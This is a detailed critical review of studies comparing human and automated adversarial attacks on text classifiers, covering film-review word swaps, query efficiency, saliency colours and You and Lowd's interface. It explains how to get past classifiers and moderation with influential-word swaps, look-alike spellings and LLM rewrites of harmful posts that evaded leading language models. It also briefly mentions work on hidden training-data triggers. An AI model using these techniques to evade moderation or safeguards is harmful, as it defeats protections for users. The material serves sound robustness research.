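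The confusion may come from mixing two studies. Morris and colleagues tested a version of TextFooler with strict limits, and its 13.9% success rate on one set of film reviews is below the 28% valid success rate of people in Mozes and colleagues' experiment. But Mozes and colleagues ran the programs with their ordinary limits, and nobody judged the human edits by the stricter standard. People might do better than a strictly limited program, but this experiment does not test that. Pfründer and colleagues' own experiment, in which people and a language model rewrote whole statements, does not support the claim either. They discarded 70 of 293 human rewrites because the meaning had changed, and none of the model's.

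### How long reviews hide reversed phrases

The "neatest" example passed the check because raters judged the sentiment of the whole review. In a long review, a program can reverse the meaning of one sentence and leave enough criticism elsewhere to keep the overall rating negative. The programs' shares of 82% to 93% therefore show that the reviews kept their verdict on the film, but many of them may contain a sentence that contradicts it.

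Shorter texts have less context to preserve their sentiment when words are changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed readers using texts of at most 50 words, and the readers labelled only 55.4% of BAE's texts correctly, whereas 82% kept their sentiment here. For SememePSO, the figures are 63.5% and 82%. The gap is much smaller for TextFooler, at 85.9% and 93%, and Genetic's figure is only slightly lower in the survey. Length cannot explain the whole difference, because Dyrmishi and colleagues also counted individual answers instead of averaging several raters, and deliberately included heavily altered texts. BAE has the largest gap, as one would expect of a program that sometimes replaces words with their opposites.

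The same leniency applied to the people's edits, which makes their 58% look worse. One careless synonym would rarely have changed the rating of a whole review, so writers must often have changed the sentiment in several places to move the average rating by more than a point on a five-point scale.

For a stricter test, raters could judge whether each changed sentence still makes the same claim. People might do better on this test than on the overall rating, because the unchanged sentences around the programs' single swaps would no longer raise the programs' scores. The crowdworker's edits to the insomnia review are weak evidence for this, since they come from only one review.

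### Naturalness and grammar

Mozes and colleagues compared naturalness only among the texts that had kept their sentiment. They checked the grammar of all 170 reviews with LanguageTool. The naturalness figures below are for successful attacks, and a higher number means a greater loss of naturalness from the original.

| | Loss of naturalness (points) | Errors per review | Reviews with more errors than the original (%) |
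|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 11.2 | 34.7 |
| Genetic | −0.16 | 11.1 | 37.1 |
| BAE | 0.20 | 15.0 | 92.4 |
| SememePSO | 0.17 | 11.0 | 22.4 |
| TextFooler | 0.67 | 11.7 | 56.5 |

None of the differences in naturalness between people's successes and a program's is statistically significant, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that they are equally natural. Genetic's successes, for example, could be anything from much more natural than people's to very slightly less natural. The negative figure for Genetic would mean that its edits improved the reviews, which is hard to believe because it replaced "ever seen" with "always observed". The figure more likely reflects the small number of texts and the noise in the ratings.

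People's clearest advantage is in failed attacks, which lowered naturalness by 0.14 points on average, compared with 1.30 for BAE. A failed attack has no direct use, but the difference suggests that people damage a text less when they get stuck. BAE keeps replacing words until it has changed nearly 10% of the review.

The original reviews already averaged 10.8 errors each according to LanguageTool, many of them probably because preparing the texts removed the apostrophes from words like "can't". People added 0.4 errors per review, about as many as Genetic and SememePSO. BAE added more than four and is the only attack that differs significantly from the rest. Mozes and colleagues conclude that people introduce fewer errors than most of the attacks. This is true of the share of reviews with added errors, although SememePSO's share was even lower.

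### Whether people are more efficient

People's main advantage over the best programs was that they needed fewer queries, since their text was no more valid or natural. Mozes and colleagues report that people needed 10.9 queries on average for a successful attack, while BAE needed 293, TextFooler 515, Genetic 3,558 and SememePSO 140,956. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin call this the most striking finding of the experiment, and Pfründer and colleagues repeat it.

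The averages cover only attacks that changed the label and kept the sentiment. People's failed attempts took 17.5 queries each, and they had many more failures than TextFooler. If all queries count, including those for failed attempts and for texts that lost their sentiment, people still needed far fewer per valid example (about 50) than TextFooler (about 570). This estimate assumes that successful attacks took as many queries when they lost the sentiment as when they kept it.

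According to a footnote in the paper, the 10.9 queries do not include those the web page made to work out the saliency colours. The page has to query the classifier about once per word to colour a review, and film reviews in this collection average about 215 words.

The programs' totals include the queries used to rank words by importance, which can be a large share of the total for attacks like TextFooler and BAE. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran a similar attack on business reviews. It averaged 187 queries when it ranked the words first and 61 when it took them in random order. The success rate fell only slightly without the ranking, from 33.2% to 29.9%.

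In the next table, people's total also covers producing one set of colours per review. The right-hand column is again a new estimate, made the same way.

| | Reported queries per successful attack | Estimated queries per valid example |
|---|---|---|
| People, without saliency queries | 10.9 | 50 |
| People, with one set of colours per review | – | 810 |
| TextFooler | 515 | 570 |
| BAE | 293 | 1,060 |
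| Genetic | 3,558 | 19,300 |
| SememePSO | 140,956 | 172,000 |

By this count, people are less efficient than TextFooler and slightly more efficient than BAE. The paper does not specify whether the page recalculated the colours after every round of changes. If it did, people's total would rise to about 11,000, and they would be more efficient than only Genetic and SememePSO.

Comparing people with Genetic and SememePSO is not a demanding test. Yoo and colleagues found that SememePSO's search method used 6.3 times as many queries as a simpler one that was nearly as successful. When they allowed only a small number of queries, programs that began by ranking the words did relatively well on reviews, while the search methods of Genetic and SememePSO did worse.

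Programs can also succeed with very few queries if they hardly search. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, tested a program that takes words in random order and replaces each with the least similar of its 50 nearest neighbours. On single sentences from film reviews, it changed the label 78.3% of the time with an average of 10.6 queries, almost the same number as people needed. However, it replaced 27% of the words, and nobody checked whether the sentences kept their meaning. Under strict limits on similarity, it needed only 5.3 queries but succeeded just 12.3% of the time. A low query count is therefore no evidence of a special human skill. These figures do not show that a program could match people on the same task, though, because single sentences are easier to attack than full reviews.

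Mozes and colleagues point out that nobody could ask a person to make thousands of attempts at one review, and they suggest limiting the programs to as many attempts as people get. Nobody has run that comparison on these 170 reviews.

Query counts also leave out the time writers spend. Queries matter to an attacker if a service charges for each request or blocks users who send too many. A researcher with a copy of the classifier can run queries easily, so the main constraint is the writers' time. The fourth task took an average of 111 minutes for four reviews, or about 28 minutes per review. Dividing this by the valid success rate of 28% gives about 98 minutes of work per valid example.

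The true figure could be lower. The standard deviation between workers was 120 minutes, so a few very slow ones must have raised the average. Some of them may have left the page open while doing something else. The rule of 15 rounds also forced writers to continue after an early success. Mozes and colleagues had expected the work to take less than an hour. Even if the four reviews took an hour, a valid example would take about 53 minutes.

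### Every writer could see the saliency colours

All 43 workers saw the coloured words unless they switched them off, so their attacks were assisted. The 49% success rate therefore does not show what people can do with only the label and the confidence. No group worked without the colours, so the experiment also cannot show whether the colours helped.

The colours could have helped writers by showing them which words mattered most to the classifier. But in a film review, many of those words are likely to express the opinion, so a writer who keeps changing them may change the opinion too. This might be one reason why so many of the human edits lost the original sentiment, though only a comparison with unaided writers could show whether it was.

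Writers could switch the colours off, but this does not provide that comparison, because those who did so might differ from the others in skill or patience. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin say the colours were meant to make the task easier, but they cannot be certain whether workers used them. Their analysis of which words people replaced offers some indirect evidence.

The interface by You and Lowd separates the two conditions. Manual mode shows the writer only the classifier's prediction, and Saliency mode adds the coloured words. A study can measure the effect of the colours by giving the two modes to comparable writers.

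Such a study would also need to record more about the writers. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin note that the 2021 data contain nothing on the workers' language skills or experience with similar tasks. Each worker edited only four reviews, so a few especially capable or careless people could have noticeably affected the results.

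## Finding out which words people change

An edit log records every version of a text that a writer tried and the classifier's output for each one. Comparing consecutive versions shows which word the writer replaced, the new word, its position in the text and how much the classifier's confidence changed. Many edits together reveal a strategy. A writer who first replaces "dreadful" and "boring" is probably thinking about the reviewer's opinion, while one who tries replacing "movie" and "times" may be probing for quirks of the classifier.

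Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin analysed the logs from the film-review experiment, in which crowdworkers replaced single words and saw the classifier's new confidence after each round. They wanted to know how people had succeeded with so few queries, and compared the human edits with the four programs' edits to the same reviews.

The comparison includes only texts that kept their original sentiment. By the raters' judgments, that leaves at most about 126 of the 170 human texts, and about 78 of those are failed attacks. The human texts contain 1,303 replaced words, and judging by the reported averages, roughly a third of these come from successful attacks. The selection also leaves out the many cases in which people fooled the classifier by changing the opinion. It removes far fewer of TextFooler's successes, so the comparison covers people's most careful work but roughly the usual output of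 the programs.

### Common words, similar meanings

The table summarises the main measures. An effect size expresses a difference relative to how much the values vary, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The second column gives the average difference in frequency, converted from a logarithmic scale. Distance in meaning compares numerical representations of the old and new words, and a lower number means the words are more alike.

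| | Drop in word frequency (effect size) | New word is rarer by a factor of | Distance in meaning | Replaced words that express sentiment (%) | New words that express sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.47 | 22.9 | 20.7 |
| Genetic | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| BAE | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.69 | 16.5 | 4.3 |
| SememePSO | 0.8 | 11 | 0.66 | 21.8 | 20.8 |
| TextFooler | 0.8 | 12 | 0.57 | 19.8 | 14.2 |

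People and programs differ most clearly in word frequency, which the researchers counted in the classifier's training data. All four programs tend to replace common words with much rarer ones. SememePSO changed "film" to "photoshoot" and "really" to "sheerly", and TextFooler changed "good" to the Spanish "buen". A classifier has seen few examples of such words, which may be why they mislead it. People mostly used ordinary words, such as "producers" for "makers", in both successful and failed attacks. A defender who looks for unusually rare words would therefore probably catch fewer human edits than automated ones. Workers with larger vocabularies might choose rarer words, but the researchers did not record their language skills.

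People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every program except Genetic. Genetic has an advantage on this measure because it picks its candidates using the same kind of word representations that the researchers used to measure closeness. TextFooler has the same advantage but still scored worse than people.

The measure could not score words without a representation, which excluded 24% of the human pairs and 42% of BAE's. BAE sometimes produces fragments such as "liest", so its replacements may be worse than its score indicates. Some pairs with very low distances are not synonyms, such as SememePSO's "positive" and "negative" or TextFooler's "two" and "three". In a separate comparison of whole texts, people's versions were also the closest to the originals overall. Among successful attacks alone, BAE's and Genetic's texts were slightly closer than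 people's, but the difference was not significant.

People were sometimes careless with individual words, though. The human replacements that changed sentiment most include "best" to "worst", "love" to "hate" and "bad" to "great", all in reviews whose overall sentiment stayed the same. These are only the most extreme pairs, but they suggest that reversed phrases are easy to miss in long reviews, in human edits as well as automated ones.

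### How often people change opinion words

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin counted opinion words using a standard list that gives words such as "like" and "great" a sentiment value. They conclude that people target such words more than the programs do. But among the words removed, the differences are small, and only the one between people and BAE is statistically significant. More than three-quarters of the words people replaced are not on the list. The paper also doesn't report what share of all the words in the reviews are on the list, so it is hard to tell how strongly people or programs favoured opinion words.

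The new words differ more. People usually put in about as many opinion words as they took out, whereas BAE replaced most opinion words with neutral ones. This is what you would expect from people trying to reword a review without changing its verdict, but SememePSO's figures are almost the same.

The significance tests treat every replaced word as an independent observation. But the 43 workers contributed about 30 words each, and words chosen by the same person for the same review are likely to be similar. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the tests imply, particularly for small differences like these. All the data also come from one collection of informal film reviews, and people may choose words differently in other texts, such as news articles. Freer tasks, such as rewriting whole statements, which Pfründer and colleagues studied, let people change cues that comparing word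 pairs would miss.

### Where and when they make changes

People replaced words near the beginning and end of a review more often than in the middle, and so did TextFooler and SememePSO. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin suggest that readers pay more attention to those parts, but that would not account for the two algorithms, which don't process a review from start to finish. A likelier explanation is that reviewers tend to state their verdict there, so those parts contain more words worth changing. Human edits at either end lowered the classifier's confidence about as much as edits in the middle, so position itself seems to offer no advantage.

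Genetic and BAE spread their edits evenly. This is surprising for BAE, which, like TextFooler, starts with the most influential words. One possible reason is that roughly four-fifths of BAE's edits come from failed attacks, in which it moves on to less and less influential words. TextFooler nearly always succeeds, and it stops once it does.

Human edits lowered the classifier's confidence most in the early rounds, and the average gain fell sharply after about the sixth. People may have run out of good ideas by then, but there are other possible explanations. Writers who succeeded early may not contribute to the later averages, which would then come mostly from difficult reviews and less skilled writers. The rule that everyone had to submit at least 15 rounds may also have led to some half-hearted edits. Separating these explanations would require following the same writers and reviews from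 round to round instead of averaging over whoever is left.

### Why the logs cannot show that saliency helped

The web page coloured each word by its saliency, so one might try to use the logs to judge whether the colours were useful. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin calculated three correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

- **Order of edits (−0.05).** People replaced salient words very slightly earlier than others. Saliency accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in when they replaced a word.
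- **Success of the attack (0.26).** Attacks on more salient words succeeded more often. Average saliency accounts for about 7% of the variation in success.
- **Effect of a single round (0.12).** Replacing more salient words lowered the confidence a little more.

The researchers cannot be certain that the workers used the colours, so the paper overstates its results when it concludes that people "tend to utilise word saliencies".

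The correlation with success would probably appear even if nobody had looked at the colours. Saliency measures the effect of removing a word, and replacing a word also removes it. Even if a writer chose words at random, replacing a salient word would tend to lower the classifier's confidence more than replacing another word, making the label more likely to change. This doesn't always happen, because the new word can restore the confidence lost by removing the old one, but the correlation is still little evidence of how the writer chose.

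Differences between the reviews could produce the same pattern. A review is easier to attack when the classifier's label depends on two or three words, each with high saliency, than when the evidence is spread over fifty words, each with low saliency. Success would then go together with high saliency whatever the display looked like.

People may also find the salient words without help, since many of them are obvious opinion words like "awful". The near-zero correlation with order doesn't prove that people ignored the colours either, because a writer could replace only brightly coloured words but do so in the order they appear in the text. The paper doesn't compare the words people replaced with those they left alone in the same review, which would be more informative. Even that comparison could only show which words people prefer to replace, not whether the colours helped them.

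### Collecting spellings that people already use

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin hoped that programs could use human strategies. The two best-developed attempts at this start from finished texts rather than edit logs. People wrote these texts to get past a classifier or a moderator, or simply for effect.

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected altered spellings from more than 18 million sentences, mostly from social media, Wikipedia discussions and news comments. Their program, ANTHRO, finds variants of the same word by extending an old method for indexing surnames by sound. The old method keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO also recognises look-alike characters, such as "@" for "a", and can keep more than one letter at the start. It then groups words with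 the same code and discards those whose spelling is too far from the original. It finds "demokRATs" for "democrats" and "dirrrty" for "dirty", and gathered over 600,000 variants in total.

The attack works much like TextFooler, except that it replaces influential words with these variants instead of synonyms. Le and colleagues tested it on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They compared it with TextBugger, a program that creates misspellings by fixed rules such as swapping neighbouring letters. Even when other software removed accents, restored look-alike characters and corrected spelling before classification, ANTHRO succeeded in 73.7% of cases on average, compared with 66.3% for TextBugger. ANTHRO's lead comes entirely from RoBERTa (84% compared with 64%), which distinguishes capital from small letters, so a spelling like "demokRATs" can mislead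 it. ANTHRO did worse than TextBugger against BERT (63% compared with 69%), which ignored capitals in this test.

Human raters preferred ANTHRO's spellings to TextBugger's. They saw about 50 pairs of altered texts next to the originals and chose the version in each pair that kept the meaning better. ANTHRO scored 0.82 with crowdworkers and 0.75 with professional annotators, where 0.5 would be an even split. It scored about 0.7 with both groups when they chose the text that a person was more likely to have written. These scores only compare ANTHRO with TextBugger, and raters can prefer a text that isn't a valid attack.

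The paper's best-known success rates, 82.7% against BERT and 90.7% against RoBERTa, come from a different version of the attack, which chooses from both ANTHRO's and TextBugger's spellings. This version had the highest success rates, but it scored only 0.64 and 0.68 for preserving meaning, and another attack scored best on that measure.

Collected spellings can also help defenders. Training a BERT classifier on variants from a separate set of news comments cut ANTHRO's success rate from 71–82% to 30–41%, but the combined attack still succeeded about 70% of the time.

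Later work supports the idea that real alterations differ from invented ones. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025) released a human-checked test set of altered words from real online comments and found that it differed from sets made by programs. *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,591 sentences with disguised characters from emails reported in connection with Bitcoin fraud. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial language model, correctly restored 72% of the words in these sentences but only 50% in artificially altered ones. Real attackers may disguise their text less thoroughly because their victims have to be able to read it. Similarly, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that heavier use of coded spellings made a text harder to detect but also harder to understand. The readers in that experiment were language models, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to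 people.

### Learning to imitate human attackers

Collecting spellings captures only changes that someone has already made. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) instead trained a language model to write new attacks in the style of human ones, to make classifiers more robust. They trained on the first of three rounds of human attacks in ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, so that they could test on later attacks that the classifier had not seen.

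They built two generators. One, direct imitation, takes the given sentence and the correct label and learns to produce what the human attacker wrote. The other adds a small classifier that steers the text towards the correct label during generation. Both use T5, which is about as capable as the BERT classifier under attack, so that improvements would not simply come from using a stronger model.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy after training on the human attacks from round 1 and on whatever each method added. With three possible answers, guessing would give about 33%.

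| Added to the human examples | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler's examples | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack's examples | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Direct imitation | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Imitation with steering | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Imitation raised accuracy on the later rounds by about 7 to 11 points, while word-swapping programs helped little or lowered it. When the researchers trained the same generators on ordinary sentence pairs instead of attacks, accuracy on the later rounds stayed between 28% and 34%, so the benefit seems to come from the human attacks and not just from more text. The result is weaker for hate speech, where steered imitation improved the classifier's score for separating hateful and harmless text from 0.78 to 0.80 in one later round and from 0.77 to 0.79 in the next. Both gains are within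 the margin of error.

Only 39% of the texts from direct imitation had the correct label, compared with 51% of TextFooler's, yet the imitation texts were much more useful for training. Sinha and colleagues could not explain this surprising result. Wrong labels can damage a classifier, but other properties of the examples evidently also affect whether they help.

The method also needs far more human examples than the 48 or so valid ones from the film-review experiment. With 500 attacks, direct imitation helped in round 3 but not in round 2. With about 1,000, it helped in both rounds, and it worked best with the full set of 16,900. Nobody tested the improved ANLI classifiers against new human attackers, who might have quickly found other weaknesses.

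*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches by having a language model rewrite text using strategies from 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation. The rewrites got past seven leading language models 80.3% of the time on average while remaining understandable, as judged by another language model.

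## Giving writers an automated attack's candidate words and word scores

A program that imitates human attackers needs a large collection of their texts to learn from. You and Lowd instead built an interface that uses an automated attack to help human writers. It shows them the attack's candidate words and word scores for a sentence and lets them choose which words to use. The interface can also hide this information, so researchers can compare writers with and without help. So far, You and Lowd have published only a pilot, in which they tested the interface on themselves.

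### Four ways to attack a sentence

The interface offers texts from two datasets. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and Hatebase contains online comments that may be abusive. The target classifiers are two RoBERTa models, one trained on each dataset. Three automated attacks, BAE, PWWS and TextFooler, provide the help. Participants work on a small set of texts in each of four conditions.

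In Auto, the baseline condition, participants only read and rate a text that one of the attacks has already altered. They get no explanation of how the attack selected the changes.

In Manual, they rewrite an original text without hints. Whenever they enter a new version, the classifier's prediction shows whether the label has flipped.

In Select, participants can choose from drop-down lists of the attack's candidate words for up to five key words, or type their own. An attack working alone would take whichever candidate best served its search, but a participant can skip a nonsensical candidate and pick one that makes sense, even if it fools the classifier slightly less.

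In Saliency, participants can edit as many words as they need. The interface colours each word by its influence on the prediction, with stronger colours for more influential words, and updates the colours as the text changes. Participants think of the replacements themselves.

Afterwards, participants rate grammar, plausibility, effort and how helpful the information was on scales from 1 to 5. Plausibility means the text seems natural, logical and well worded. The grammar rating covers both correct syntax and whether the text keeps its original meaning, so it is unclear how to score a grammatically correct sentence that now means the opposite. You and Lowd do say they count an attack as failed if it reverses the emotion of the text.

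The conditions differ in more than the help they provide. Select limits participants to five words, while Saliency allows further changes to repair the grammar. You and Lowd mention the confidence score when describing Select but not Manual. If writers in Manual saw only the label, part of Select's advantage might come from the confidence score rather than the candidate words.

### How the attacks score words

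The colours depend on a score for each word. BAE and TextFooler calculate it by deleting the word and querying the classifier again. Let *P*(*x*) be the classifier's score for the correct label of text *x*, and let *x*₋ᵢ be the text without word *i*. The importance of the word is

*I*ᵢ = *P*(*x*) − *P*(*x*₋ᵢ)

Jin and colleagues add a second term for words whose deletion flips the label. If *Q* is the score for the new label, then

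*I*ᵢ = [*P*(*x*) − *P*(*x*₋ᵢ)] + [*Q*(*x*₋ᵢ) − *Q*(*x*)]

With two labels, *P* and *Q* add up to 1, so *Q* rises by as much as *P* falls, and the extra term doubles the word's importance. This doesn't change the ranking, because deleting a word that flips the label always lowers *P* further than deleting one that doesn't. But if the interface scales its colours to the score, a word that flips the label would stand out twice as much.

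With three or more labels, the extra term can also change the ranking. Suppose the labels score 45%, 40% and 15%. Deleting one word lowers the top score by 5 points and raises the second-highest by 4, which flips the label, so the word's importance is 9 points. Deleting another word lowers the top score by 7 points without flipping the label, so its importance is 7 points. The first word ranks higher, but would rank lower without the extra term.

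TextAttack, the software library that You and Lowd used, has a deletion option that leaves out the extra term. Their paper gives the full formula, but they also modified the library's scripts, so it is unclear which version of the formula produced their colours.

PWWS uses a more complicated score, because Ren and colleagues wanted to take the available replacements into account. The program makes two measurements for each word. It replaces the word with a marker for an unknown word and records the fall in *P*, called *S*ᵢ. It then tries each of the word's synonyms and records the largest fall, called *D*ᵢ here. The final score is

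*H*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(*S*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*S*ₖ)

The formula for *w*ᵢ, known as softmax, turns the values of *S* into positive weights that add up to 1.

In the following invented example, a classifier labels "A dull, lifeless film" negative with a score of 80%. The calculation leaves out the article.

| | dull | lifeless | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative score with the word deleted | 45% | 60% | 78% |
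| **Importance by deletion** | **0.70** | **0.20** | **0.02** |
| Negative score with the word unknown | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| Weight *w* | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Best synonym | boring | exanimate | picture |
| Negative score with the best synonym | 70% | 48% | 72% |
| **PWWS score** | **0.036** | **0.110** | **0.024** |

Deleting "dull" lowers the negative score by 0.35 and flips the label, so its importance doubles to 0.70. PWWS ranks "lifeless" first instead, because replacing it with "exanimate" lowers the score by 0.32, enough to flip the label, while the best synonym for "dull" lowers it by only 0.10.

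The three weights are almost equal, although *S* is five times as high for "dull" (0.25) as for "film" (0.05). In PWWS, the values of *S* within one text can differ by at most 1, so no word can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how well each word's best synonym works.

This suits a program that can use only those synonyms, but it may mislead a person. In the example, PWWS colours would point a writer to "lifeless", even though the classifier relies more on "dull" and the writer might think of a better replacement for "dull" than "boring". TextAttack's version gives a word with no synonyms in WordNet a score of zero, however influential the word is. You and Lowd coloured words using each attack's own method, so the same sentence could be coloured differently for different attacks.

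### Unknown words and gradients

Mozes and colleagues also calculated their colours by replacing words with an unknown word, which, unlike deletion, keeps the word's place in the sentence. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves clear praise, whereas an unknown word before "good" could mean anything. The choice makes little difference to an automated attack. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on three datasets with three sources of candidate words, the success rates for the two methods never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points.

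Another kind of saliency uses the gradient, which describes how much the classifier's error would change if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly. A program can calculate it for all the words at once, without a separate query for each, but this requires white-box access. Yoo and colleagues used only the size of the gradient, which doesn't distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it. Deletion does distinguish them, because removing a word that counts against the label raises *P* and gives the word a negative importance.

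The table shows how often a program flipped BERT's label on 500 film-review sentences when it used WordNet synonyms and ranked the words in different ways.

| Order of words | Success rate (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 54.0 | 40 |
| Unknown word | 55.6 | 40 |
| PWWS | 58.2 | 71 |
| Gradient | 53.4 | 24 |
| Random | 53.4 | 24 |

Random order did almost as well as deletion, which makes sense because the sentences are short and the program can work through all the words if necessary. The ranking mattered more with candidate words from HowNet, another database of word meanings, where PWWS reached 73.6%, deletion 53.6% and random order 48.8%.

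People might benefit more than programs from a good ranking, since people give up after far fewer attempts. But these results can't show that, because no people took part.

### Candidate words that don't fit

Drop-down lists help only if they contain a usable word, and many of the attacks' choices are poor. In news texts reprinted by Chiang and Lee, PWWS changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos" and, in a passage about a scientist analysing a poisoned politician's blood, replaced blood with "lineage". It also changed "a company" to "amp company", presumably because "A" is the abbreviation for ampere. One of You and Lowd's own examples has a similar mistake, in which the opening words of a review, "A refreshing", became "axerophthol review". Axerophthol is another name for vitamin A.

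Any participant would reject these words, so Select should prevent the worst errors. Sometimes none of the candidates is acceptable. The participant then knows from the attack where to make a change, but still has to find a word.

### The "Pabst Blue Ribbon" example

You and Lowd give only one worked example of a successful collaboration, and it is of this kind. In it, a reviewer describes a film about four friends who drive 2,000 miles with "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink" and calls it "the ultimate road-trip".

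| Version | Name of the beer | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pabst Blue Ribbon beer | positive (62%) |
| PWWS alone | Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer | negative (84%) |
| Person with help from PWWS | Pabst cheap beer | negative (83%) |

PWWS treated "Blue" as an ordinary adjective instead of part of a brand name. Open English Wordnet, a version of the dictionary that PWWS uses, lists "blue" and "disconsolate" together under the meaning "causing dejection". For names, Ren and colleagues' original program also adds another name of the same type to the candidates, but TextAttack leaves this rule out. The rule might have added another beer brand, but it would not have removed "disconsolate".

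The person's version fools the classifier almost as strongly and is much easier to read. You and Lowd credit PWWS with finding the key text and the person with proposing the alternative. If "cheap" was the person's own idea, the candidate list didn't help here, and the colours in Saliency might have been just as useful. You and Lowd don't specify which condition the example came from. The edit also replaces two words with one, which goes slightly beyond an ordinary word swap.

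You and Lowd consider the meaning preserved. The review's verdict probably is, since "cheap" describes the beer and the film is still "the ultimate road-trip". But Merriam-Webster's entry for *cheap* includes both low price and inferior quality. A low price suits a long trip with friends, but inferior quality adds a criticism that a reader might extend to the film. Neither sense is a synonym of "Blue Ribbon", and "cheap Pabst beer" would be more natural English. Raters would therefore probably accept the edit if they labeled the whole sentence, but not if they judged each replacement.

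The original is a weak test case. The classifier was only 62% confident, so a drop of just over 12 points was enough to change the label. The sentence mostly describes the plot, and You and Lowd give the classifier's label but not the human annotators' label. Their version also seems to lack a word. In *sst test prompting output*, a file of SST test sentences, the review ends with "the ultimate redneck road-trip". That wording makes the praise more ambiguous, and readers might disagree about the sentiment even before anyone edits the sentence. Independent ratings of both versions would help, but the pilot did not include any.

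### What the pilot found

You and Lowd collected 532 adversarial examples from SST-2 by using the interface themselves. They present the results as bar charts with a short commentary and no table of the underlying numbers. According to the commentary:

- **Success.** Assisted writers had success rates comparable to those of the automated attacks, which may still be higher. Writers in Manual did worse than in any other condition.
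- **Grammar and plausibility.** Texts that people wrote, with or without help, scored higher on average than the programs' texts.
- **Queries.** People needed fewer queries than the programs.
- **Effort.** Attacks took people more effort, but Select and Saliency were easier than Manual.

If these patterns are real, assisted writers succeed almost as often as a program and produce better text, which could give them the highest valid success rate. This is presumably why the abstract calls the combination "more effective" than people or programs alone, since the commentary doesn't say it has the highest success rate. But the paper doesn't combine success and quality into one measure, and readers can't do so accurately from the charts.

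The larger problem is that You and Lowd wrote and rated the texts themselves. They had designed the interface, expected the assisted conditions to do better, and knew which condition each text came from. Without meaning to, they could have tried harder in Select or rated the results more generously. They also knew how the attacks worked, so Manual may have been easier for them than for an ordinary writer, which would make the benefit of help look smaller.

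The finding about quality is the most believable, because other studies with independent raters have found that automated attacks often damage grammar and meaning. The claim that help raises people's success rate has no comparable support. Mozes and colleagues gave saliency colours to every writer, so their experiment cannot confirm that claim.

The amount of data is also hard to judge, because the paper doesn't report how the 532 texts divide between the conditions or how many flipped the label. Elsewhere, You and Lowd use "adversarial examples" for submissions that include failed attacks. With an equal split, each condition would have 133 texts, and two success rates near 50% would have to differ by about 12 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That figure is optimistic because it treats the texts as independent, although so few people wrote them.

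The query comparison may have the same gap as the one by Mozes and colleagues. In the full study, You and Lowd count only a person's attempts as queries, which leaves out the queries needed to produce the colours and candidate words. If they counted the same way in the pilot, a writer who made five changes to a 20-word sentence could have used about 120 uncounted queries for the colours alone, because the interface updates the colours after every change.

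The pilot therefore shows that the interface works and that its designers could produce several hundred edited sentences with it. That justifies a proper experiment, but not You and Lowd's conclusion that collaboration is "essential" for testing classifiers.

### The planned study

You and Lowd planned to recruit about 54 adult native English speakers at their university, including some experts in linguistics or language processing. Participants would work in person so that researchers could explain the task and answer questions. Each would submit about 45 edited texts, 15 in each of the three writing conditions, for a total of about 2,430. You and Lowd hoped to get at least 2,000 unique examples of good quality.

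Three participants would attack each text independently. If they found very different solutions, a larger group would have a better chance of finding a good attack. With 54 participants, this design would allow about 270 different texts per condition.

A separate group of 30 crowdworkers would then rate about 500 of the finished texts, with three ratings for each. This would correct the pilot's main weakness, but only for about a fifth of the submissions. The raters would judge grammar and plausibility and guess whether a person or a program had written the text. You and Lowd don't mention asking them to rate its sentiment. Without sentiment ratings, the study could measure how natural the attacks are, but not how many are valid.

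The planned pay rises with the expected time.

| Condition | Expected time (minutes) | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | under 30 | $12 |
| Manual | 60 | $28 |
| Select | 90 | $40 |
| Saliency | 90 | $40 |

These are only estimates for setting pay, but they suggest that You and Lowd expected help to slow the work. With 15 texts per condition, each text would take 4 minutes in the Manual condition and 6 in the assisted conditions. Help would then reduce the time per valid example only if it raised the valid success rate to more than 1.5 times the Manual rate. You and Lowd hope that collaboration will make attacks more efficient, but their list of measures includes queries and self-rated effort and omits time.

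The three participants with the most examples that crowdworkers rated as high-quality would receive double pay. This gives writers a reason to care about quality as well as the label. However, 500 rated texts would average at most about nine per participant, which is too few to rank 54 people reliably.

The paper is unclear about the order of the conditions. It first says that everyone will complete Auto and Manual before the assisted conditions, partly as training, but then says that the researchers will switch the order of the methods between participants. Both could be true if they switch the order only within each pair, but the paper doesn't say whether they do. If Manual always comes before Select and Saliency, participants will have had more practice by the time they get help, so any improvement could come from the practice or the help. Seeing the programs' edits in Auto might also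 give them ideas for Manual, particularly if the same texts appear in both.

In May 2022, the study was waiting for approval from the university's ethics board. You and Lowd's abstract in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing research, still describes the approval as pending. The archive's author page for Wencong You lists one later paper, from 2023, about hiding triggers in a classifier's training data. As of December 2026, the study appears to have no published results.

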